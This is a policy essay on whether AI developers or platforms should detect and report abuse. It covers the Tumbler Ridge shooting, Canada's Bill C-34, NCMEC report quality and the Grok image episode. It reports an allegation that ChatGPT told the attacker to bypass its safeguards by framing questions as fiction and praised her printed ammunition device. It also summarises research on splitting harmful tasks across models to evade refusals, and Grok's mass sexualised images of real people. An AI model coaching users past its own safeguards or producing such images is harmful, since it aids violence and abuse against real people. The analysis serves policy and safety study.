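Giving each company its own task leaves open who compensates the victim when several of them fail. Suppose the app company and the developer are equally to blame for damage of 100, and the app company can pay only 10. If each owes only its own half, the victim receives 60. Under joint and several liability she receives all 100, of which the developer pays 90. That protects her better, but it may lead developers to refuse business from small app companies whose mistakes they might have to pay for. Joint and several liability is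 easier to defend for CSAM, which is clearly illegal and which no legitimate business has a reason to allow, than for fraud, where an honest company may have handled a message that looked ordinary.

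## Who has the information needed to recognise abuse?

People who want developers to have the duty say that a user's requests reveal intent. Those who would give it to platforms reply that a novelist could ask a chatbot the same questions as a killer, so harm becomes visible only when someone uses the chatbot's answers. The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge is an unusually well-documented test of both claims, because the developer read the future attacker's messages and had to decide what they meant.

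### What OpenAI saw and what the police knew

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Staff closed the account without telling the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules then required for a referral.

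The teenager opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her.

The contents of the accounts are less certain. Mother Jones magazine published what it described as her conversations, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI had closed the first account because she asked about mass killings at a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly told her how to get around its safeguards by leaving out real places and presenting her questions as fiction. Mother Jones later reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

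On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The police had other information about her. Officers had gone to the home several times because of her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and she had been hospitalised more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. On one visit in the two years before the attack, police seized guns, which they later returned to their lawful owner. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes search-warrant applications that mention her mental health problems and fascination with firearms. But the police wrote these applications after the attack, and the documents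 are so heavily redacted that they reveal little about what officers knew beforehand.

OpenAI could therefore see what she was asking about. She had also told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, although it is unclear which account she used. The company presumably did not know about the police visits, the hospital stays or the guns. The police knew about all three, but apparently not about the conversations. Many people who never hurt anyone would match what OpenAI knew or what the police knew, but far fewer would match both.

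Other companies had smaller pieces of information about her. She had built a mall-shooting game on Roblox, and about five months before the attack she joined a forum for videos of real violence, where she posted pictures of guns. US prosecutors have also charged an American man with conspiracy, alleging that he helped her plan the attack and was in contact with her that day.

A referral in June 2025 would have let the police combine the two main pieces of information, but it is much harder to say whether it would have saved anyone. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the police had returned the seized guns only about a month before the attack. If that is right, the police could have had a warning from OpenAI on file when they decided to return them. But soon after the shooting, the police said they did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from, so keeping the seized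 guns might have made no difference.

### The new referral threshold and the lawsuits

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by the time of the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts several months earlier, and no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a referral. He stated that OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

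The number of other accounts reported to the police under the new criteria, and what happens to those users afterwards, would be a better test of the criteria than a claim that one would have reported a person now known to have killed eight people. Such a claim is easy to make in hindsight. The letter includes neither the number of reports nor their outcomes.

The victims argue that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police. Families had filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California by September, when 30 more plaintiffs joined them, including teachers and pupils who were at the school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province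 sued later that month over the same failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In motions quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company says the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI is arguing about where to hold the trial, but in doing so it lists other institutions that might have noticed something. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet.

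On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, apart from passages about weapons and explosives and a few other redactions. Outsiders should then be able to check much of what Mother Jones reported. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the American law that restricts disclosure of users' messages, but Corley found it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, developers will have one less legal reason to hesitate before warning the police, though other privacy laws may still restrict them.

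OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI was already looking for dangerous users in June 2025, when its software flagged the first account in the Tumbler Ridge case and people reviewed the results. A duty to detect would have added nothing for that account, though people often cite the case as a reason to impose one on developers. A duty to report might have helped, depending on its threshold.

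The second account is a better argument for a duty to detect. The company's search failed, and if Mother Jones is right, the conversations included evidence of physical preparation. An object she had already made is much harder to explain as fiction than a violent scenario. A duty to search competently for banned users who return might have brought that evidence to a reviewer.

The case also provides some support for each side of the disagreement. Her requests alarmed the reviewers, as supporters of developer duties would expect. But the reviewers could not tell whether the requests reflected a plan or a fantasy, and she may have needed only the word "hypothetically" to get answers from the model.

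### Bill C-34, Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, four months after the shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. It separates searching from reporting, much as the first account suggests (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

Under clause 12, nothing in the act requires an operator to "proactively search content" to identify harmful material, except that regulations may require technology that stops users from uploading child sexual abuse content. Clause 17 requires the commission to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should send, and how. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

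That is a lower threshold than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, because it requires only suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. The closed account would probably have met it. But the commission could choose narrower circumstances in the guidelines, since it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account. Clause 17 also refers to when an operator "should" notify the police, and does not itself require notification.

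The bill's rules for chatbots come closer to a duty to detect. They would require operators to have crisis intervention measures, which The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes as covering self-harm, suicide and violence. A chatbot cannot respond to a crisis that it has not recognised. An operator might argue that recognising a threat in the current conversation is different from searching stored conversations, because the model processes each message anyway. The bill's definitions do not settle how to distinguish the two.

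The bill limits which services count as chatbots. A chatbot must work over the internet, be publicly accessible in Canada, hold a conversation and be capable of simulating a sustained human relationship. It must also have many users, unless the government designates it as risky. An open-weight model on somebody's own computer falls outside the definition, and a nudification app with an upload button and no conversation very likely does too. The bill also exempts private messaging on social media, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

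According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the House of Commons debated the bill in October and then sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to take up amendments in the new year, and the government's majority to decide which ones succeed (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The main disputes so far are over a ban on accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content, so the rules on notifying the police could pass largely unchanged.

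### Where the developer's view ends

OpenAI could read the Tumbler Ridge conversations because they took place on its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot read conversations that take place on systems run by others.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much abuse comes from such models. A finished picture seldom shows which model made it, and hotline analysts need to establish only whether the picture is illegal. The available evidence also differs by type of abuse.

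Open-weight models appear to matter a great deal for CSAM. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. It examined about 11,000 and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where no one could detect them. People who trade in CSAM have reason to avoid a service that may report them, so they probably still prefer open-weight models.

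Sexual images of adults come from both open-weight models and models that developers host themselves. At least two of the nudification sites that Mantzarlis tested appeared to use an open-weight model. But Grok, which xAI runs on its own machines, has probably been the largest single source that outsiders have measured. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The estimate includes people in revealing clothes as well as nudes, so it is not a count of illegal images, but it still shows that much abuse can take place where the developer could see it.

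Most of the published cases of AI-enabled fraud and violence come from developers' own misuse reports. These reports necessarily leave out open-weight models, so they cannot show whether fraudsters mostly use ChatGPT or are just more likely to be caught when they use it.

#### Customised models

Users can adapt an open-weight image model to reproduce one person's face and body. The result is often a small add-on file, which they can upload to a sharing site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford, found almost 35,000 such files that could produce deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the people depicted were women. Making a file took as few as 20 pictures of the victim and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

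Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one person may never open the file while another uses it to make a thousand pictures. But the study identifies the sharing site as a company with useful information, which people can easily overlook when debating the duties of developers and platforms. The original developer does not know that anyone has adapted its model, and a social network sees only the pictures that people post. The sharing site has a public page that may name the woman and describe what the file is for. Searching such pages is also far less intrusive than reading conversations, since the uploader meant them to be public.

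Most of the files in the Oxford study were on one site, Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned content depicting real people. Within weeks, the technology news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models depicting real people to Hugging Face. Anyone searching only one sharing site would therefore have lost track of many of these files.

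#### Business customers

Even a developer that keeps its model private may not see how people use it. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation for businesses, the company could keep their requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Even for those customers, it scanned uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and kept any it flagged.

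Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such an arrangement. Under it, software can still refuse an abusive request on arrival, but a reviewer cannot go back through earlier requests. That matters most for abuse that is visible only as a pattern, like the spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered.

Some customers reach a model through a cloud company instead. Amazon's Bedrock service rents out other companies' models, and according to its documentation, those companies have no access to customers' prompts. This makes them almost as unable to detect abuse as the developers of open-weight models. However, Amazon can still check for abuse on Bedrock, while nobody can monitor a model running on a home computer.

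#### Tasks spread over several services

A careful abuser can also split a task between models so that no single company sees enough to recognise the abuse. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model that refused harmful requests, and the harmful parts to a weaker model that refused less often. In one test, a well-protected image generator made an ordinary picture and an open-weight model then made it explicit. On several harmful tasks, combining two models succeeded much more often than using either alone.

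The developer of the capable model would have had nothing to detect in that test, however good its classifier, because the request it received was harmless. A stricter legal duty could only lead the developer to refuse more requests for ordinary pictures.

Fraudsters already spread scams across several companies' services. In August 2025 Meta and OpenAI described a scam they had disrupted together, which was run from Cambodia and offered people money for simple online tasks. The fraudsters used ChatGPT to write an opening text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, then moved their targets to Telegram and had them like videos on TikTok before asking for a deposit. OpenAI could see the drafting and WhatsApp could see new accounts contacting strangers, but neither could see the whole fraud.

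Tumbler Ridge is a simpler version of the same problem, since the user only had to move from one OpenAI account to another. If OpenAI could not recognise her on its own service, a competitor with no record of her would have had even less chance.

### What platforms cannot see

Platforms see how people use AI output, but they often can't see the request that would explain that use, and sometimes can't see the output itself.

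End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the platform carrying it cannot. WhatsApp has long used it for all personal messages, and Meta began making it standard in Messenger in December 2023. Meta's servers cannot compare a fake nude sent this way with a hash list. Scanning messages on the user's own phone, as some have proposed, would recover this information but would require inspecting private correspondence.

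Even when messages are encrypted, WhatsApp can see when an account was created, how many strangers it contacts and what its profile picture shows. Meta said it had closed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. If a recipient reports a message, WhatsApp also receives up to the last five messages from that sender.

How much a platform learns from such reports depends on whether the recipient is the victim. Someone who receives a blackmail threat or a suspicious investment offer has a reason to report it, although shame or fear may stop them. When a student sends a fake nude of a classmate to a group chat, the recipients are his friends, and the classmate may not know the picture exists. Two offenders who exchange CSAM will not report it. When messages are encrypted, platforms therefore have a fair chance of learning about fraud but very little chance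 of learning about private collections of abusive images.

Platforms can see public posts but can seldom interpret them. Pictures of guns are lawful and common, especially in rural areas where people hunt. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the only unambiguous post was a livestream on the video site Twitch, in which the attacker sat in a car with two guns and said she had shot people. The livestream lasted 20 seconds, and her mother and half-brother were already dead. If platforms alone had the duty to detect planned violence, they would often have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

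In fraud cases, the platform can watch an advertiser for weeks, while the model developer may see only a request for one persuasive paragraph. The claim that harm becomes visible only when AI output is used is therefore much stronger for fraudulent advertising than for mass violence, where waiting until then would mean detecting the abuse only when the attack happens.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

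Most of the existing evidence starts from cases that an individual company caught. A better study would take a random sample of confirmed abuse cases from police forces, hotlines and banks, and trace each one back through the companies involved. Police already seize phones and computers in many of these cases, and the devices may reveal which software the offenders used and sometimes the requests they made to it.

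The researchers would first measure the share of cases in which a hosted model played a part. They would then show experienced reviewers the requests from those cases, mixed with similar-looking requests from innocent users, without revealing which were which. Mixing them is essential because almost anybody can recognise a warning sign after reading about the attack. The researchers could test posts and account records from platforms in the same way.

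Multiplying two of these results gives the largest share of abuse that developers could detect alone. If 60 per cent of cases involved a hosted model and reviewers recognised half of those from the requests, developers could catch at most 30 per cent of all cases by reading requests, even with software as good as the reviewers. If reviewers recognised 60 per cent of all cases from what platforms held, the case for giving platforms the main duty would be stronger, provided that platforms received that evidence before most of the harm occurred. The results would almost certainly differ between CSAM, fake nudes of adults, fraud and violence, so the study would need a separate sample for each.

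It should also test combinations of records. If reviewers could recognise a planned attack only after seeing both the chatbot conversations and the police file, as may have been true in Tumbler Ridge, a rule about when the AI company or the police must contact the other would help more than extra searching by either.

Such a study is feasible but would need cooperation from companies being sued over the same records. It would also have to begin with new cases, because logs that a developer keeps for only 30 days will be gone long before most investigations end.

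## Do legal duties produce useful reports or too many poor ones?

Supporters of legal duties expect them to reveal hidden abuse. They argue that companies know about more abuse than they disclose and could easily find more, so the law should make them report it. Sceptics expect companies to protect themselves by reporting anything that looks remotely suspicious and leaving the police to assess it, if they can be punished for staying silent and lose nothing by sending a mistaken report.

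Legal duties can produce both useful reports and too many poor ones, and the American CyberTipline has examples of each. How bad the problem of poor reports gets depends partly on how rare serious abuse is, and it makes up a tiny share of what most services handle.

### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

Suppose a chatbot company screens 100 million conversations, of which 100 contain a real threat of violence. Its classifier catches 90 of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations, or about 100,000. Even with this low false-positive rate, only about one flag in 1,100 identifies a real threat, a precision of about 0.09 per cent.

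The problem is more the rarity of threats than any defect in the software. With a million conversations for every threat, even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half its flags to be right, a classifier that catches 90 of every 100 threats could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million innocent conversations.

The usual remedy is human review. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each flagged conversation, recognise 80 per cent of the real threats and wrongly pass on 1 per cent of the innocent ones. The company could also make its classifier stricter before review, so that it wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of innocent conversations but catches 60 threats.

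| Arrangement | Real threats reported | Innocent conversations reported | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | None |
| Classifier, then review | 72 | 1,000 | 7% | 8,300 hours |
| Stricter classifier, then review | 48 | 100 | 32% | 840 hours |

Human review greatly improves precision, but it is expensive and misses some real threats. At 100 million conversations a day, the second arrangement would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The assumed error rates may also be too optimistic, because the innocent conversations that reach reviewers are the ones that most resemble threats. As the Tumbler Ridge case showed, reviewers can read a future killer's messages and decide against a referral.

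The police would probably prefer the bottom row. A company penalized only for missed threats would prefer the top row, because it catches the most threats and costs the least.

### Amazon's million reports

Something close to the case in the table's top row happened in 2025. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 1.5 million of them had some connection with generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon AI Services, the account through which Amazon reports what it finds in data for its AI projects, sent 1.1 million of these, and none of its reports contained anything the police could act on.

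Amazon had been collecting images and videos from the public web to train its models. Before using them, it compared them with known CSAM, removed any matches and reported each one to NCMEC. It set a loose threshold for matches to avoid missing anything. The reports named no suspect and did not include the file. In a statement published in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed to act on them, and that it used a separate channel to keep them apart from its other reports.

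The public misunderstood what the reports contained. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user had made an abusive image, had asked for one without success, or had uploaded an old photograph to alter it. Amazon ticked it for matches in training data, which accounted for about 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports from all companies in the first half of 2025. The New York Times then published an article under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence.

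The newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the total also included attempts to make such images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction was also wrong, but Bloomberg did not establish until January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculated that at least 78 per cent of the reports behind the headlines were unrelated to AI-generated abuse. She blamed the form as well as Amazon, because NCMEC had known for about a year that companies used the checkbox to mean different things. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its systems, but that the quality of a report is limited by what the company chooses to include.

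Amazon also conceded to Engadget in January that its loose threshold produced a high percentage of false matches. In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers had since checked the matches and found that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports concerned real CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671.

That is a precision of 0.4 per cent from hash matching, which people usually regard as the reliable method. Amazon had scanned billions of items, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000, no worse than the hypothetical classifier above. Hash matching loses its advantage if a company loosens the threshold and scans a huge collection of mostly innocent files.

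The loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning training data. Losing a million innocent pictures out of billions will hardly affect a model, whereas a real abuse image could do harm. Amazon's mistake was to file a report every time the filter removed something. The reports identified nobody, so no innocent user came under suspicion, but NCMEC had to process them all. The 4,376 real finds were also useless at first, because NCMEC needs a web address before it can ask a host to take an image down, and Amazon did not supply the addresses it had until after the review.

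This episode gives sceptics of legal duties some support, but less than it seems to. US law did not require Amazon to search its training data. An unreviewed match, found using a threshold deliberately set to allow false matches, probably did not give the company the actual knowledge that triggers the duty to report. Amazon reported more than the law required, presumably because reporting too much seemed safer than reporting too little.

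### The rest of the AI-related reports

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. All the figures are minimums.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
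| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000 reports. About 182,000 of them, in the first, third and fifth rows, fit what most people understand by AI-enabled child abuse. That is nearly three times the total for every kind of AI-related report in 2024, but roughly an eighth of the 1.5 million. In 40 per cent of the 330,000, the company had not given enough detail for NCMEC to work out how AI was involved.

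Companies also fail to notice AI-generated material. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files marked only about 11,000. The companies' labels therefore greatly undercounted AI-generated images, even though the headline count greatly overstated them.

### What the REPORT Act brought to light

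Supporters of legal duties have better evidence in the REPORT Act, which extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement in May 2024. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023, when reporting was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), the NCMEC vice-president told a Senate subcommittee that the act was exposing for the first time how widespread the crime was online. Reports of enticement, a broad category that includes sexual blackmail, also more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million.

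The act's duty to report probably explains most of the increase in trafficking reports, because trafficking did not become twelve times as common in two years and few companies had reported it before. The act did not require companies to search, so a duty to report can evidently reveal a good deal without a duty to detect. But some of the increase came from extra searching. Meta (2026) attributed the growth in its enticement reports to expanded detection as well as compliance with the act.

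Permission to search can matter at least as much as a duty to report. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy rules removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until lawmakers restored that legal basis, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The companies' duty to report under American law had not changed.

A count of reports is still a weak measure of trafficking. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures do not measure how common a crime is, how many children it affects or how many cases the police open. This is hard to reconcile with Shehan's description of the figures as a more realistic reflection of the problem. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown steadily over the previous decade, largely because social media had gained users. It also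 found that about half of the companies it examined published no transparency data or very poor data.

HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* gives 62,891 trafficking reports for the first half of 2025. If that count is comparable with the annual one, only about 43,000 arrived in the second half. Traffickers are unlikely to have cut back so sharply, and it is more probable that companies were still learning what to report and that some of the early reports were duplicates. Meta acknowledges that it sent a burst of duplicate and near-duplicate reports of all kinds in mid-2025, after it expanded scanning on Instagram.

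### How good are the new reports?

The most useful figure would be the share of the 105,877 trafficking reports that helped police find a child or an offender, but nobody seems to have published it. Most of what is known about quality comes from NCMEC's complaints to Congress about particular companies, and much of it concerns Meta. In 2025, Meta filed nearly 1.2 million of the roughly 1.5 million reports of enticement and trafficking, so its reporting practices largely determine how well the REPORT Act works.

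NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with these reports and said that the police could not pursue many of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28 per cent of Facebook reports and 36 per cent of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. The police judged more than 80 per cent of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because officers may be more likely to comment on reports that wasted their time.

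Any duty that relies on classifiers is likely to run into a problem Meta has had. Meta uses software to estimate whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. When it found such a user in a sexual conversation, it reported the conversation but did not adequately explain why it thought the user was a minor, so police could not persuade judges to authorise requests for the account's records. A classifier's score may justify a closer look by the company, but a judge wants to know what the score is based on. Meta now explains the technology, adds the user's profile text and includes at least 30 messages, in case the user mentions an age.

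The organisation that receives the reports can also make them less useful. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC agreed on a new category for sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, so that these reports would not go straight to the regional task forces. According to Meta, an error in NCMEC's software sent them there anyway until January 2026, and correcting it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45 per cent. If Meta's account is right, a sorting error caused a large part of what looked like careless reporting.

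Across the whole CyberTipline, more than 10 per cent of industry reports in 2025, or at least 2.1 million, lacked the information to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's mistaken reports make up about half of these. NCMEC says it referred 18.8 million reports to the police as containing sufficient information and classed 4.5 million as informational. These figures add up to more than the total number of reports, so the categories must overlap and do not cleanly measure usefulness. A referral also means only that NCMEC judged that an investigator had something to start from.

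A complete report can help police identify a victim quickly. In February 2026, NCMEC received images of the sexual abuse of an infant boy. Data embedded in the files pointed to a possible address in Louisiana, and police identified the child and arrested a suspect within five hours of the referral. NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025. Supporters of broad reporting can reasonably say that a few cases like this justify many useless reports, but only if the useless reports do not delay the urgent ones.

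### What the Stanford study found in 2024

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is mainly concerned with delay. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms. It concludes that the CyberTipline leads to rescues and arrests, but that officers cannot accurately tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might look alike even though one concerns a child in danger and the other a widely shared meme. One of the simpler remedies it proposes, described in Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*, is for platforms to label viral material separately.

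Much of that has happened. Meta now groups copies of viral content into a single report, which contributed to a large fall in the number of reports in 2024. NCMEC's software recognises files that its staff have already labelled, so they can concentrate on new ones. This saves a lot of work, because only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. The REPORT Act also let NCMEC store CSAM in the cloud. Since January 2026, police forces have been able to send seized files to NCMEC electronically instead of posting them on a drive.

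The Stanford researchers also feared that new AI-generated images would overwhelm the system. The number identified so far is modest. NCMEC labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, compared with 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. The true number could be much higher, because staff may not recognise the most realistic images. Amazon's attempt to keep abuse images out of its models created the biggest AI-related burden on the CyberTipline in 2025.

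AI companies seem to be inexperienced at reporting. NCMEC named 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left adequate location information out of more than half of them. Four were AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. The police could use fewer than 10 per cent of xAI's 135,000 reports until the company resubmitted them with fuller details of the users.

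### Forms, thresholds and feedback

A poor report can be mistaken or merely incomplete, and these faults need different remedies. TikTok sent NCMEC pictures of adults and clothed children, so it needed to check more carefully before reporting. Grindr, a dating app for adults, needed to include more information in its reports. Only 35 per cent of them included any location information in 2024, and the share fell to 4 per cent in 2025. Grindr could leave this information out because the law lets companies decide most of what a report contains.

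The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that NCMEC supports, would require fuller reports. For AI services, the form should replace the single checkbox with separate options for a generated image, a failed attempt, an altered photograph and a match in training data. Companies should also report how they detected the material, whether a person has looked at it and, if AI was involved, what the user typed. They need to be able to answer that they don't know. Otherwise a rule about content might lead them to collect more data on every user just to complete the form. A developer that finds an image on the public web has no suspect to name, so its report should go into a separate queue for getting the image removed.

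Police may need a warrant to open a reported file if no one at the platform has looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to view email attachments that Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had opened them. In the western states the court covers, human review therefore saves investigators time even when the software was right. Other appeals courts have been more willing to allow such searches without a warrant.

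The threshold for flagging material should depend on what the flag leads to. Fairly weak evidence is enough for removing a picture from training data or refusing a request, but not for sending someone's name to the police. Where there are too many flags for people to read, a company can at least have staff check a random sample. If Amazon's staff had checked 1,000 of its matches at random, they would probably have found about four real ones, and the company would have known within days that its reports were nearly all wrong.

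Companies also need to learn what happened to their reports. Police give feedback on only some of them, so a company has little information to use when it adjusts its software. Investigators could record the outcomes of a random sample of each large company's reports, and NCMEC could publish the share that proved useful. Random sampling would also remove the bias in figures like Snapchat's.

Publishing precision alone would tempt companies to report only the most obvious cases, because doing so raises precision. In the invented example, the stricter classifier had the highest precision of the three arrangements but missed more than half the threats. Regulators would need a second measure to detect this problem. NCMEC has already used one with Roblox, when it compared the company's reports of sadistic exploitation with the public's reports about Roblox and found that the company had sent strikingly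 few.

Attention from Congress has improved reports somewhat without any change in the law. Senator Chuck Grassley began an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and xAI includes relevant prompts. The committee credits the inquiry, but NCMEC had noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI early in the year, and Meta had begun its changes in 2025. Most of the evidence so far is of new procedures, so the share of 2026 reports that investigators close for lack of information will be a better test.

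## Do liability and fines change what companies do?

Companies improved during Senator Grassley's inquiry without a change in the law, but supporters of legal duties doubt that this usually happens. They expect companies to pay for detection only when missing abuse costs them more than finding it. Others think that pressure from publicity, customers and business partners works faster than the courts. They can point to Civitai, which banned content depicting real people after payment companies put pressure on it.

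The Grok case is the best available test of these claims. Elon Musk's company xAI made the chatbot and owned X, where the abusive pictures appeared, so neither xAI nor X could blame a separate company. Within a month, both had faced almost every kind of pressure that either side considers effective.

### Two weeks in January

Grok has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph that somebody has posted, and it publishes the result in reply. On 31 December 2025, two days after a new image-editing feature became available, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

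The newspaper ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million from a random sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children.

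The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it is based on only 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the finding, because the Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and some of these images may have been legal.

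Musk first put the responsibility on users, warning on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By 9 January, the British prime minister had said he was open to banning X, and the European Commission had ordered the company to preserve its documents about Grok, according to Fortune (2026). Overnight on 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying customers. NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* found that people could still use Grok to undress strangers in images on its app and website, and in a private tab on X.

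Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Elsewhere in Grok, X would block such pictures only in countries where they were illegal. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January.

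### Where the cases stand

None of the main regulators appears to have fined either company over the images so far.

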